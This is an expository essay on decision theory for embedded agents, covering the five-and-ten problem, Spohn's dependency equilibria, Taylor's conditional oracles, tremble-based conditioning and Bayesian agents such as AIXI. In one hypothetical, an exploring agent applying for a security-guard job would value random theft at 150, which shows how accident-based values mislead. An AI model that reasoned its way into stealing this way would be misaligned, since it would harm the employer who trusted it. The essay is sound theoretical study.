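The five-and-ten problem has only one player and one decision. A game theorist would assign the bills payoffs of 5 and 10, and the only Nash equilibrium would be to take the $10, with no trembles needed. The agent's difficulty arises earlier, because it has to derive the payoff of 10 from its own beliefs.

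Selten's slips also affect only which move a player makes, so a move has the same payoff whether or not she intended it. In the cosmic ray example, the payoff depends on why the agent takes the $10. If trembles come entirely from damage, the value of taking the $10 stays at −90, however small the probability of a tremble.

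## Small mistakes in an agent's beliefs about its own act

A game theorist can avoid conditioning on a player's own move by treating it as a free variable, but not if the move is to count as evidence about the other players. Wolfgang Spohn counted it as such evidence in a theory of games he thought of in the early 1980s. He put the theory aside because he doubted that it made sense, and published it in 2003.

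### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, wanted to show that cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can be rational. He starts with a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' acts and allows the acts to be correlated. Each player rates an act by the expected payoff conditional on it, as EDT does.

His first definition calls a joint distribution an equilibrium if every act with positive probability has at least as high a conditional payoff as every alternative. He points out at once that this is flawed, because an alternative with probability 0 has no conditional payoff. The official definition uses limits. A joint distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … with these properties:

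- Each distribution in the sequence gives every combination of acts positive probability.
- The sequence converges to p.
- For each player, if p gives act a positive probability and b is any other act, then the limit of the expected payoff given a is at least the limit of the expected payoff given b.

Take the twin prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate, and consider these trembles:

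| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 − δ − 2δ² | δ² |
| Agent defects | δ² | δ |

If δ is 0.01, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.9898/0.9899, or almost exactly 2. Defecting is worth (3 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.01)/0.0101, or about 1.02. As δ shrinks to 0, the two values approach 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. It qualifies because these trembles make an agent's defection strong evidence that the twin defects too. If lone defections had probability δ and joint defection δ², defecting would be worth 3 in the limit, but mutual cooperation would still qualify because Spohn's definition requires only one suitable sequence.

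*Elliptic curves in game theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that infinitely many dependency equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma are better for both players than mutual defection. Its sequence for mutual cooperation doesn't work, because it makes a lone defection by the second player much more likely than a joint one. Defecting is then worth 3 to that player, not 1 as the paper states. The conclusion still holds, because the trembles in the table do work.

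Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and a curve of mixed equilibria connects it to mutual cooperation. For any x between 0 and 1, one of these equilibria has each player cooperating with probability x, and both acts are worth 1 + x. For example, when x is 0.5, the twin cooperates with probability 0.75 if the agent cooperates and 0.25 if the agent defects, and either act is worth 1.5.

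Spohn also proves that any combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if every player does at least as well in it as in some Nash equilibrium. He assumes in the proof that when anyone departs from the combination, everyone has almost always switched to the Nash equilibrium. A player who departs can then expect no more than her payoff in that equilibrium, so she has no reason to depart.

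Spohn admits that such beliefs look like "causal nonsense". The players choose separately, so neither choice can cause the other, and each could depend on the other only through a causal loop. He replies that correlated acts may have a common cause. In the 2003 version, Spohn traces an action to the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions), and two players' decision situations could have a shared origin. The players remain free to break the connection, in which case they defect. A later draft by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, likewise keeps the players' choices causally independent and gives up only their probabilistic independence. CDT still recommends defecting, and limits don't settle the old dispute over whether it is right.

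### How the boundary cases depend on the definition

When every combination of acts has positive probability, a dependency equilibrium is a distribution that gives all of a player's acts the same conditional payoff. This condition is equivalent to a set of polynomial equations, whose solutions form the Spohn variety. The difficult cases lie on its boundary, where some acts have probability 0.

Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, first try requiring the conditional payoffs to be equal in the limit, even for acts of probability 0. This excludes some obvious equilibria, such as both players choosing Bach in the game "Bach or Stravinsky". In this game, two people want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they separate, they get nothing. When both are certain to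 choose Bach, the first player gets 2, but Stravinsky can't be worth more than 1 to her under any trembles, so the two payoffs can't be equal in the limit.

They then relax the definition by letting the sequence contain negative or even complex numbers in place of probabilities. For almost all games, this brings back every Nash equilibrium. It also allows every combination of definite acts, including the one where the agent cooperates and its twin defects. The agent gets 0 there but would get at least 1 by defecting. For defecting to be worth only 0, the twin would have to cooperate with a conditional "probability" of −1/2. Spohn's own definition excludes this outcome. The relaxed version lets a computer algebra program calculate bounds on the set of equilibria, but nobody could hold the beliefs it allows.

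A few Nash equilibria fail even the relaxed definition. In one of Portakal and Windisch's games, the first player's chosen act is worth 0.5 on average, and her other act pays −1 whatever the second player does. No sequence can make the two values equal, although she is plainly right to prefer 0.5. This equilibrium does satisfy Spohn's inequality.

All versions produce a great many equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the Nash equilibria of a typical game, which are isolated points, with its high-dimensional Spohn variety. The variety is a curve when two players have two acts each and has four dimensions when they have three each.

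### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Spohn takes the payoff of each combination of acts as given, so a lone player choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill takes the $10. He doesn't explain how an agent could work out a joint distribution that includes its own choice, and a program that tries to do so by simulating itself never finishes.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program can give the oracle a number p and the code of any program, including its own. The oracle answers yes if the probability that the given program returns 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

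The randomness prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, as would one that always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and both answers are permitted. An oracle is called reflective if its answers remain correct even for programs that use that same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also show that agents following CDT with a shared reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to play it.

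EDT can still fail with such an oracle. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor suggests that the natural way of asking it about conditional probabilities would give arbitrary answers when the condition has probability 0. One oracle would then lead the agent to take the $10 and another would lead it to take the $5, and both would be correct about the agent.

### Taylor's conditional oracle

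Taylor replaces the question with a comparison of two conditional probabilities. Her conditional oracle receives four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and answers whether m₁ is more likely to return 1 given that n₁ returns 1 than m₂ is given that n₂ returns 1. She considers a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1, so there are finitely many possible questions, and an oracle is a table with a yes or no for each.

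The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over these tables. One table is drawn, and every program uses it. The distribution therefore determines the probability of each program's output, including the agent's act. A distribution is fully mixed if it gives every table positive probability.

The rest of the construction specifies what counts as answering correctly. Let Q be the distribution that the questions are about, and R the distribution that answers them. To avoid dividing, Taylor multiplies out the comparison, so that R must answer yes with probability 1 if

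P(m₁ and n₁) × P(n₂) > P(m₂ and n₂) × P(n₁),

where Q supplies the probabilities and each letter stands for the program's returning 1. If the inequality goes the other way, R must answer no. When n₁ or n₂ has probability 0 under Q, both sides are 0 and R may answer anything. This is the usual gap, and a distribution that had only to answer questions about itself in this way could still choose the $5.

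Taylor closes the gap with limits. She says Q "leads to" R if a sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q while correct answers to questions about those distributions approach R. Q also leads to any average of the distributions that this rule allows. A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself.

At least one reflective distribution always exists, because of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex space a set of points in the same space. If each of these sets is nonempty and convex, and the rule's graph includes all its limit points, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. Taylor checks the conditions:

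- The sets are nonempty. Anyone can turn Q into a fully mixed distribution by blending in a little of one. Correct answers about the blend exist, since each question separately requires a yes, a no or nothing. As the blend shrinks back to Q, at least some sequence of these answers converges.
- The sets are convex, because the rule includes averages.
- The graph includes its limit points, because Taylor defined the rule by adding them, and she shows that taking averages afterwards does no harm.

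### Why the agent takes the $10

In the five-and-ten problem, a program representing the world returns 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. The agent's program queries the oracle about whether the world program is more likely to return 1 given that the agent takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. If the answer is yes, the agent takes the $10.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Answer required without limits | Answer required with limits |
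|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Yes |
| 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Either | Yes |

The first row contains the self-confirming error. Without limits, an oracle that always answers "no" makes the agent certain that it will take the $5, and that certainty makes "no" an acceptable answer. Taylor proves in four steps that limits remove this possibility.

1. Suppose Q is reflective. Then Q is an average of distributions, each of which is a limit of correct answers about fully mixed distributions that approach Q.
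2. Each of those fully mixed distributions gives some probability to tables that answer yes and some to tables that answer no, so the agent has a positive probability of taking either bill.
3. Given that the agent takes the $10, the world program returns 1 with probability 1. Given the $5, it returns 1 with probability 0. The correct answer is therefore yes, with probability 1, however rarely the agent takes the $10.
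4. A limit of 1s is 1, and so is an average of 1s. Q therefore answers yes with probability 1, and the agent takes the $10.

With this solution, the agent never takes the $5, whereas an agent that explores occasionally takes an act it thinks inferior to keep that act's probability positive. The programmer also doesn't have to pick a value for the missing conditional. A reader of Taylor's post summarized the construction as an oracle that is always right but is also a limit of oracles that are slightly wrong.

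The third step depends on the payoff being the same whatever leads the oracle to answer yes. The world program runs on the agent's output, so an error in the oracle's answer still produces a real $10 bill, and the agent's circuits are undamaged. The agent in the cosmic ray example had no such guarantee.

The theorem also covers only finite sets of programs, and Taylor left open whether conditional oracles exist for infinite sets. For ordinary reflective oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) finds that some are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it settles on the right one, but nothing indicates when a guess is final. The paper describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as critical but hard to justify.

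### Three bills

The conditional oracle answers only yes or no, so an agent choosing among three bills needs two programs. The first either takes one bill or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. Taylor originally offered a proof that such an agent takes the best bill. She then added a correction, in which the first program can take the worst bill or pass control, and the second chooses between the middle bill and the best.

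With bills of $5, $10 and $15, suppose the agent is certain that the first program passes control and the second takes the $10. The second program has an output even when it never gets control, so the trembles can link the two outputs. Suppose the first program takes the $5 while the second outputs "$15" with probability 0.01, and that each of the other slips has probability 0.0001. Given that the second program outputs "$15", the agent usually ends up with $5, and its expected payoff is

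(0.01 × 5 + 0.0001 × 15)/0.0101, or about $5.10.

The agent expects about $10 given "$10". The correct answer is to take the $10, and this remains so as the trembles shrink in the same pattern. The distribution is reflective, and the agent forgoes the $15.

Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability 0. The second program avoids the $15 because taking it would be a sign that the first program had taken the $5. Changing the order doesn't reliably help. If the first program can take the $10 and the second chooses between $5 and $15, trembles that link passing control with choosing the $5 will keep the agent at $10. Taylor suggests allowing questions with more than two answers, so that one program could compare all three bills. That would fix a single choice among three options, but she considers the difficulty serious for problems that really involve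 several decisions and for games whose players share a goal.

Taylor also noticed a similarity to the folk theorems of game theory. In a game repeated indefinitely, players can sustain almost any outcome by threatening to punish whoever departs from it, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her. Even players with identical goals can be stuck with a bad outcome if each expects punishment for trying to improve it. The three-bill agent is in a similar position with its own other program. Taylor saw a possible limit on these threats. When an agent conditions on its own zero-probability act, it considers some worlds where others punish it and some where it punishes someone else, so perhaps the imagined punishments cannot be as harsh as possible for everyone at once.

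### Games between such agents

When several of these agents play a game, they all use the same table, so their acts can be correlated. If every combination of acts has positive probability, the equilibria are exactly the distributions in which, for each player, every act has the same conditional payoff. These are Spohn's fully mixed dependency equilibria, derived in a different way. When some combinations have probability zero, the equilibria are harder to describe completely, but small games show the pattern.

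| Game | Payoffs | Some of the equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | As above | Both cooperate and get 2; both defect and get 1 |
| Chicken | Swerving pays 4; going straight pays 5 if the other swerves and 0 if not | A line of mixtures in which each expects 4; one swerves and gets 4 while the other gets 5 |
| Stag hunt | Hunting hare pays 1; hunting stag pays 2 if both do and 0 if not | A line of mixtures in which each expects 1; both hunt stag and get 2 |

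In chicken, both players would do slightly better if each independently went straight 10% of the time, since each would then expect 4.05. But a player who knew this would expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from going straight and 4 from swerving, so the oracle would have to tell both to go straight every time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, EDT guarantees cooperation between twins only if both put literally the same question to the oracle. They then get the same answer from every table, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1 under any trembles, and the five-and-ten proof applies. If each twin asks a separate question about its own payoff, the tables can give different answers to the two questions. Mutual defection then remains possible, because trembles in which one player cooperates alone make cooperation worth almost 0.

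Agents that share an oracle at least agree about what to infer from a surprise. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) imposes a similar requirement on correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an act to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. After a recommendation that should have had probability 0, all the players derive their beliefs from one perturbed distribution. Some earlier refinements let different players draw different conclusions from the same event. However, agents can still share a conclusion that isn't sensible, since they could all accept the trembles that support an irrational threat.

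### What the agents do in the rare cases

Taylor raised what is probably the most damaging objection to her own construction. The construction ensures that every act has a conditional value, but not that agents behave even remotely sanely in the worlds that determine that value. Those worlds have vanishing probability, and the conditions for a reflective distribution allow agents to do anything with vanishing probability.

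Selten's players make mistakes independently and respond sensibly to one another's mistakes, whereas Taylor requires only that the nearby distributions be fully mixed. These distributions are usually not reflective, so the agents in them need not be acting on correct answers, and the agents' mistakes can be correlated in any way.

*Two Notions of Best Response* makes this freedom explicit for a single player. It puts upper and lower bounds on the value of a zero-probability act, and it counts an act as a best response if some infinitesimal change in the probabilities would make it no worse than the others. Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is certain that both will defect. Defecting is worth 1, and cooperating could be worth anything from 0 to 2, depending on what the twin does in the infinitesimally likely case that the agent cooperates. Both acts therefore count as best responses.

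Taylor wanted conditional beliefs to meet two further requirements. First, no agent should have a positive probability of taking a strictly dominated act, which she defines as an act whose outcomes are all worse than every outcome of not taking it. Second, this should remain true after conditioning on any group of agents taking acts that are not dominated. An agent considering an unexpected but reasonable act could then rule out that everyone else had gone mad. She thought these requirements might be easier to meet when all the agents have the same goal, because agents with conflicting goals might take dominated acts as a form of extortion. Her conditional oracles don't meet them, but she suggested that a similar construction using infinitesimals might.

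## Why the answer depends on which mistakes are assumed

Taylor worries that her construction lets agents do anything in the rare cases. The same worry applies to every method that relies on trembles, which are small probabilities of acting by mistake. A short proof shows that if an act has probability 0, then for any claim about what it would lead to, however implausible, some sequence of trembles shrinking to 0 supports that claim.

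### Trembles that support any story

Let P be the agent's probabilities over finitely many worlds, and let A be an act to which P gives probability 0. Let Q be any probability distribution over the worlds in which the agent does A. Now mix the two, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

Pₙ = (1 − 1/n)P + (1/n)Q.

1. Pₙ gives A probability (1 − 1/n) × 0 + (1/n) × 1 = 1/n. This is positive, so the ratio formula applies.
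2. For any statement B, Pₙ gives "A and B" probability (1 − 1/n) × 0 + (1/n) × Q(B) = Q(B)/n.
3. Dividing the second result by the first, the probability of B given A is Q(B), whatever n is.
4. As n grows, Pₙ converges to P, because no statement's probability differs between them by more than 1/n.

So Q is a limit conditional for A. Since Q could be any distribution over those worlds, P does not restrict the limit conditionals. If several acts have probability 0, a designer can choose a separate Q for each.

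Some definitions require every world to have positive probability at each step of the sequence, which Pₙ may not satisfy. But a designer can add a much smaller share, say 1/n², of a distribution that gives every world positive probability. Given A, that share becomes negligible next to Q's, so the limit is still Q. Pruss's spliced Popper functions allow the same freedom without using limits.

One might reply that real agents make mistakes, so the right tremble is a matter of fact. Pruss (2026) considers this reply in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* but is not entirely satisfied with it.

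### Slips and damage

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5, and only two accidents could make it take the $10. Its hand might slip, in which case it simply gets $10. Or a cosmic ray might damage its circuits, with the usual $100 repair bill. If a slip has probability s, damage has probability d and the two never happen together, then the value of taking the $10 is

(10s − 90d)/(s + d).

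As with infinitesimals, only the ratio of s to d matters. The $10 is worth more than $5 to the agent if slips are more than 19 times as likely as damage. In the table, δ is a small number that shrinks to 0.

| Slip | Damage | Value at δ = 0.1 | Value at δ = 0.01 | Value at δ = 0.001 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | δ | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| 0.99δ | 0.01δ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| δ | δ² | 0.91 | 9.01 | 9.90 | 10 |
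| δ² | δ | −80.9 | −89.0 | −89.9 | −90 |

In every row, the agent approaches certainty that it will take the $5. Yet it should switch to the $10 in the second and third rows and keep to the $5 in the other two. If a designer alternated between the last two patterns, the value would have no limit.

*Embedded Agency* has its own version of the cosmic ray case, in which an agent always goes left because it believes only damage could send it right. The case is awkward because this belief is accurate. The agent never goes right on purpose, so only damage would take it there.

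The same is true of the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. The agent avoids the $10 if its circuits are sound, so taking the $10 would imply that they are damaged, however rare damage is. General uncertainty about the situation may not help either. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual error when reasoning about that case.

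The standard five-and-ten problem avoids this trouble because the agent gets $10 in every world where it takes the $10 bill, so every Q gives the right value. This is why the conditional oracles in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* succeed. A designer who allows for damage can get the same result by choosing the Q in which the bill pays $10 and nothing else changes. Passing the five-and-ten problem is therefore weak evidence for a method based on trembles, because whoever specified the worlds, or Q, had already decided what taking the $10 was worth.

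### Accidents and policies

Suppose engineers measure the accidents and find that slips are a thousand times as common as damage. Taking the $10 then has an expected value of about $9.90, so the agent takes it. A realistic tremble works here because a $10 bill taken by accident is worth as much as one taken on purpose.

That isn't always so. In another case from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code. She may be unable to predict a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, but she won't hire an agent whose code makes it steal. Suppose the job is worth 100 and the loot 50. The agent gets 150 if it steals at random and 100 if it stays honest, but an agent that steals as a policy isn't hired and gets 0.

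The value of stealing, given that the agent steals at random, stays at 150 however rare the random thefts are. That figure is correct for accidental thefts, but an agent that uses it to decide what to do will decide to steal, and won't get the job.

### Two approximations to one event

The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox in probability theory is closely related to this difficulty. It arises when two reasonable ways of approximating an event of probability 0 by events of positive probability lead to different answers.

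Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, give an example with two independent quantities, X₁ and X₂, that each follow the same bell curve centred on 0. If we learn that the two are exactly equal, we can treat this as the limit of their difference approaching 0 or of their ratio approaching 1. The first approach gives X₁ a probability density proportional to exp(−x²), which peaks at 0. The second gives a density proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at 0. The densities differ because pairs with a small difference form a strip of even width along the line X₁ = X₂, whereas pairs with a ratio near 1 form a wedge that narrows to nothing at the origin.

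The same happens on a globe. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the surface, and we learn that it lies on a particular meridian. If we approximate the meridian by a strip of even width, the object has a 1/3 chance of being within 30° of the equator. If we use the wedge between two nearby lines of longitude, which is widest at the equator, the chance is 1/2.

Trésor and Lukashchuk propose that the modeller state in advance how to measure the distance between possibilities. Their method then multiplies the probability of each possibility by a factor that falls with its distance from the event, and makes the factor fall more and more steeply. For a given measure of distance, there is at most one limit. They accept that someone still has to choose the measure, but the choice is now explicit and sometimes testable. They simulated tracking an object's orientation, with 2,000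 trials at each noise level. Intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time reliably did so only if the analyst measured distance the way the instrument did. On real data about the Earth's ancient magnetic field, measures that accounted for the curvature of the sphere predicted slightly better at 7 of 11 sites than one that ignored it.

Others think the question is badly posed. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, argue that statisticians condition on a variable, such as the waiting time for a bus, and never on a bare event of probability 0. This gives them a distribution for each possible value of the variable, and they use the one for the value they observed. Small intervals around that value are a natural approximation to it, but an arbitrary event of probability 0 has no natural approximation.

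Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, reaches a similar view about programming languages for statistics, one of which lets users specify the shrinking events themselves. He proves that the resulting limits can't all belong to one probability distribution. The target event has probability 0 within each larger event, so its limit is 0. But each larger event has a limit of 1, which in an ordinary probability distribution would force the target event to have probability 1 too. This objection doesn't affect trembles because they keep the event fixed and change the probabilities, so A always has probability 1 given A.

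These proposals suit statisticians better than they suit an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Trésor and Lukashchuk require every neighbourhood of every point in the event to have positive probability. A meridian on the globe meets this requirement, because any patch around a point on it has positive probability. But an agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no band of worlds in which it almost takes the $10 that could be shrunk towards the worlds in which it does.

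Conditioning on the variable "which bill I take", as the other two proposals suggest, leaves open what follows from an act of probability 0, just as Easwaran's sets of alternatives do. Yan and colleagues show how little this matters in statistics by replacing the distribution for a waiting time of exactly 42 with an unrelated one. The change doesn't affect a statistician, because she has no chance of observing exactly 42. The agent also has no chance of observing itself take the $10, but it needs the distribution conditional on that act in order to choose.

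### Rules for choosing the tremble

Perhaps the simplest rule is to treat all the ways an act could happen as equally likely. The result depends on how finely the designer divides them. With one kind of slip and one kind of damage, taking the $10 is worth −40. If the designer distinguishes slips of the left hand from slips of the right, it is worth (10 + 10 − 90)/3, or about −23. With twenty kinds of slip, it is worth about 5.24, and the agent takes the $10.

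Another rule is to make worse mistakes much rarer than milder ones, as in Myerson's proper equilibrium. Applied to the two accidents, this rule makes damage negligible next to slips, so the $10 is worth 10, as it should be. But Myerson ranks a player's moves, not the different things that might accompany a single move. Ranking those the same way amounts to assuming that an untried act will have the best outcome in the model. If landing a jump between two roofs is worth 20 and falling is worth −1,000, a robot that has never tried the jump would value it at 20.

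If the designer ranks only the acts by likelihood, as Myerson did, the rule is safer but doesn't help the agent work out what each act is worth. The agent would need to know that before it could rank them, and an act's overall probability cancels out of its conditional value anyway.

### Requiring every tremble to agree

Game theorists have also tried to avoid choosing which mistakes to assume. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and looked for ones that survive all small perturbations of the game, rather than just one sequence of them. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, gives the general form of their definitions. A stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every small perturbation of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. The definitions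 differ in what they count as a small perturbation.

In the earlier game between Ann and Bob, the equilibrium in which Ann leaves fails this test. It survives if she slips to Bottom much more often than to Top, but not if she slips to Top much more often than to Bottom. The equilibrium in which Ann plays Top and Bob plays Left survives every small tremble, because each player would lose by switching.

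An agent can apply the same demand for agreement across trembles to its beliefs about its own act. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $10 with sound circuits. Taking the $10 is then worth 10 under every tremble, and taking the $5 is worth at most 5, so the belief holds under all of them. If the agent is instead certain that it will take the $5, the $10 could be worth anything from −90 to 10 depending on the tremble, so the belief holds under some trembles and not others. Demanding agreement therefore selects the $10 without any assumption about how common damage is.

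The test works because taking the $10 pays more than any outcome the model includes for taking the $5. If the model also includes a world in which the $5 bill comes with a $20 prize, an agent that expects no prize can't be certain of either act under every tremble. The larger the number of far-fetched worlds a designer includes, the less likely any belief is to pass.

Game theorists met a similar obstacle, which is one reason they select sets of equilibria. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, credit Kohlberg and Mertens with showing that solutions must be sets of equilibria, rather than single equilibria, if every game is to have a solution in which players avoid dominated strategies. Under their original definition of stability, however, some stable sets contain no sequential equilibrium. Mertens later strengthened the definition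 to fix this.

Govindan and Wilson make a good case for the strengthened version. They impose one axiom based on backward induction and two requiring that strategically irrelevant strategies and players make no difference. They prove that, in almost all sequential games, any method that satisfies these axioms selects sets that contain stable sets. But they call checking stability in applications "a forbidding task", and one shortcut they suggest is to test only perturbations suited to the context, which again requires deciding which mistakes to consider.

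### Leaving surprises unranked

A person could also admit that she does not know which of two surprises is less unlikely. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, develops a theory of choice for such a person, called structural rationality. She has definite beliefs given each event she might observe, including events of probability 0. She prefers one bet to another only if the first eventually has the higher expected utility along every sequence of trembles that yields those conditional beliefs. Siniscalchi (2020), in an earlier paper of the same title, states an equivalent condition, which is that the first bet must be better under every layered system of probabilities that generates her conditional beliefs.

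His main example is a carmaker that is virtually certain that neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars are viable. Suppose that research is free and that either technology would earn $1 million if it worked. One tremble gives batteries a 0.01 probability of working and fuel cells 0.0001, so the projects are worth $10,000 and $100. Another tremble reverses the numbers. The carmaker therefore doesn't rank the two projects, and doubling the profit from batteries would not change this. It prefers either project to doing nothing, because every tremble leaves some chance of a profit, but it does nothing if research costs any money.

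Sometimes the conditional beliefs are enough to determine which of two surprises is more likely. Suppose that fuel cells can work only if batteries do, and that if batteries work, fuel cells have an even chance of working too. Then batteries are about twice as likely to work as fuel cells under every permitted tremble, so the carmaker prefers to explore batteries.

Siniscalchi's theory ranks bets made in advance, so using it to compare an agent's own acts extends it. It also takes the conditional beliefs as given. If the agent already has a belief about what follows when it takes the $10, every permitted tremble is consistent with that belief, and an agent with function L still expects a forgery. If it has beliefs only about what follows a slip and what follows damage, and doesn't rank the two, then the $10 is worth somewhere between −90 and 10, and the agent can't compare it with 5. That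 may well accurately describe what the agent knows. But the agent has to take one of the bills, and if its program settles such cases by doing whatever it already expected to do, it takes the $5.

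## Bayesian agents that keep every action possible

Using trembles requires a designer to choose how they shrink to zero. The designer can avoid taking this limit by giving the agent a prior, the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence, that has full support over its own acts, meaning that every act has positive probability. For example, if the prior includes a hypothesis on which the agent sometimes takes the $10, that act has positive probability and the ratio formula gives it a value. The probability then reflects real doubt about what kind of agent this is, and evidence can change it.

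### AIXI and its self-predicting successors

The standard idealised Bayesian agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and acts to maximise its expected total reward. These programs take AIXI's actions as input, so AIXI can evaluate taking the $10 without assigning a probability to taking it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game.

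Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own actions too, but it keeps its beliefs about the environment separate from its beliefs about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions given everything that has happened so far. It revises the first using percepts and the second using its own actions. It chooses by working out the expected reward of taking each action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. As its self-predictions come to include these improved choices, it in effect plans further and further ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it eventually acts as well as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues proved that one of these conditions can fail. In some environments, and with some ways of measuring a program's simplicity, Self-AIXI never learns to choose optimally by its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include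 the truth.

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, has a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier exposition of AIXI, already lists "actions as random variables" as a topic for further work. Each of Joint AIXI's hypotheses predicts both what the agent does and what it perceives. When the agent takes an action, it revises the weight of each hypothesis:

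new weight = old weight × (hypothesis's probability for the action) / (agent's overall probability for the action).

An action is therefore evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it and for what they imply about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a step-by-step form of EDT.

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn from their actions in the same way. Meulemans and colleagues call each hypothesis a "universe" because it describes the agent together with its surroundings. The main difference from Joint AIXI is that these hypotheses can include a correct description of the agent. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses, so none of them describes it correctly. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, or a similar device of their own, to construct a set of universes that includes some containing the agent itself.

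### What an agent learns from its own habits

Suppose an agent chooses between the two bills every day and cares only about that day's money. It considers two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of taking the $10 each day | Payoff from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $10 bills are genuine | 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 |
| The $10 bills are forged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent with separate beliefs, like Self-AIXI, treats its own habits as unrelated to whether the bills are forged, so it values the $10 at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and takes it. An agent with joint beliefs gives taking the $10 a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. The first hypothesis contributes 0.0009 of this, and the forgery hypothesis contributes the other 92%, despite having only a tenth of the weight. The agent therefore values the $10 at 0.0009 × 10/0.0109, or about 0.83, and takes the $5.

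In this case the agent's own behaviour corrects the error. Each time it takes the $5, it gains a little evidence against forgery, because that hypothesis predicted the agent would take the $10 more often. After 24 days the $10 is worth about 5.24, so the agent takes it and finds it is genuine. But if both hypotheses had given taking the $10 a chance of 0.001, and the agent had started with a weight of 0.8 on forgery, the $10 would have been worth 2 every day.

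Meulemans and colleagues prove that joint beliefs make no difference if the prior contains no link between the agent's policy and its environment. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always contains such links, because an agent and its environment can share code.

These links can be useful. In another of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives probability 0.1 to the other being an exact copy, and 0.9 to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Both defect at first, and every round in which their choices match is evidence that they are copies. Once each thinks this more likely than not, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, and both cooperate from then on. They switch as soon as a randomly drawn policy would have had less than a one-in-nine chance of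 defecting in every round so far. Neither agent had cooperated before, but both evaluated cooperation correctly, because their defections were evidence that they were copies, and a copy would also cooperate if they did.

### The grain of uncertainty

An embedded agent's best response is the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies. To evaluate a policy, the agent replaces its prediction of its own behaviour with that policy and keeps its predictions about what it will perceive after each action. But some policies take the $10 in situations where the agent is certain that it will take the $5, and the agent has no prediction of what it would perceive after taking the $10 in those situations.

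Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty". The agent must give positive probability to every finite history of actions and percepts, and to every action that could follow one. They note that the agent can meet this requirement by giving any positive weight to a single hypothesis under which all actions and percepts are random.

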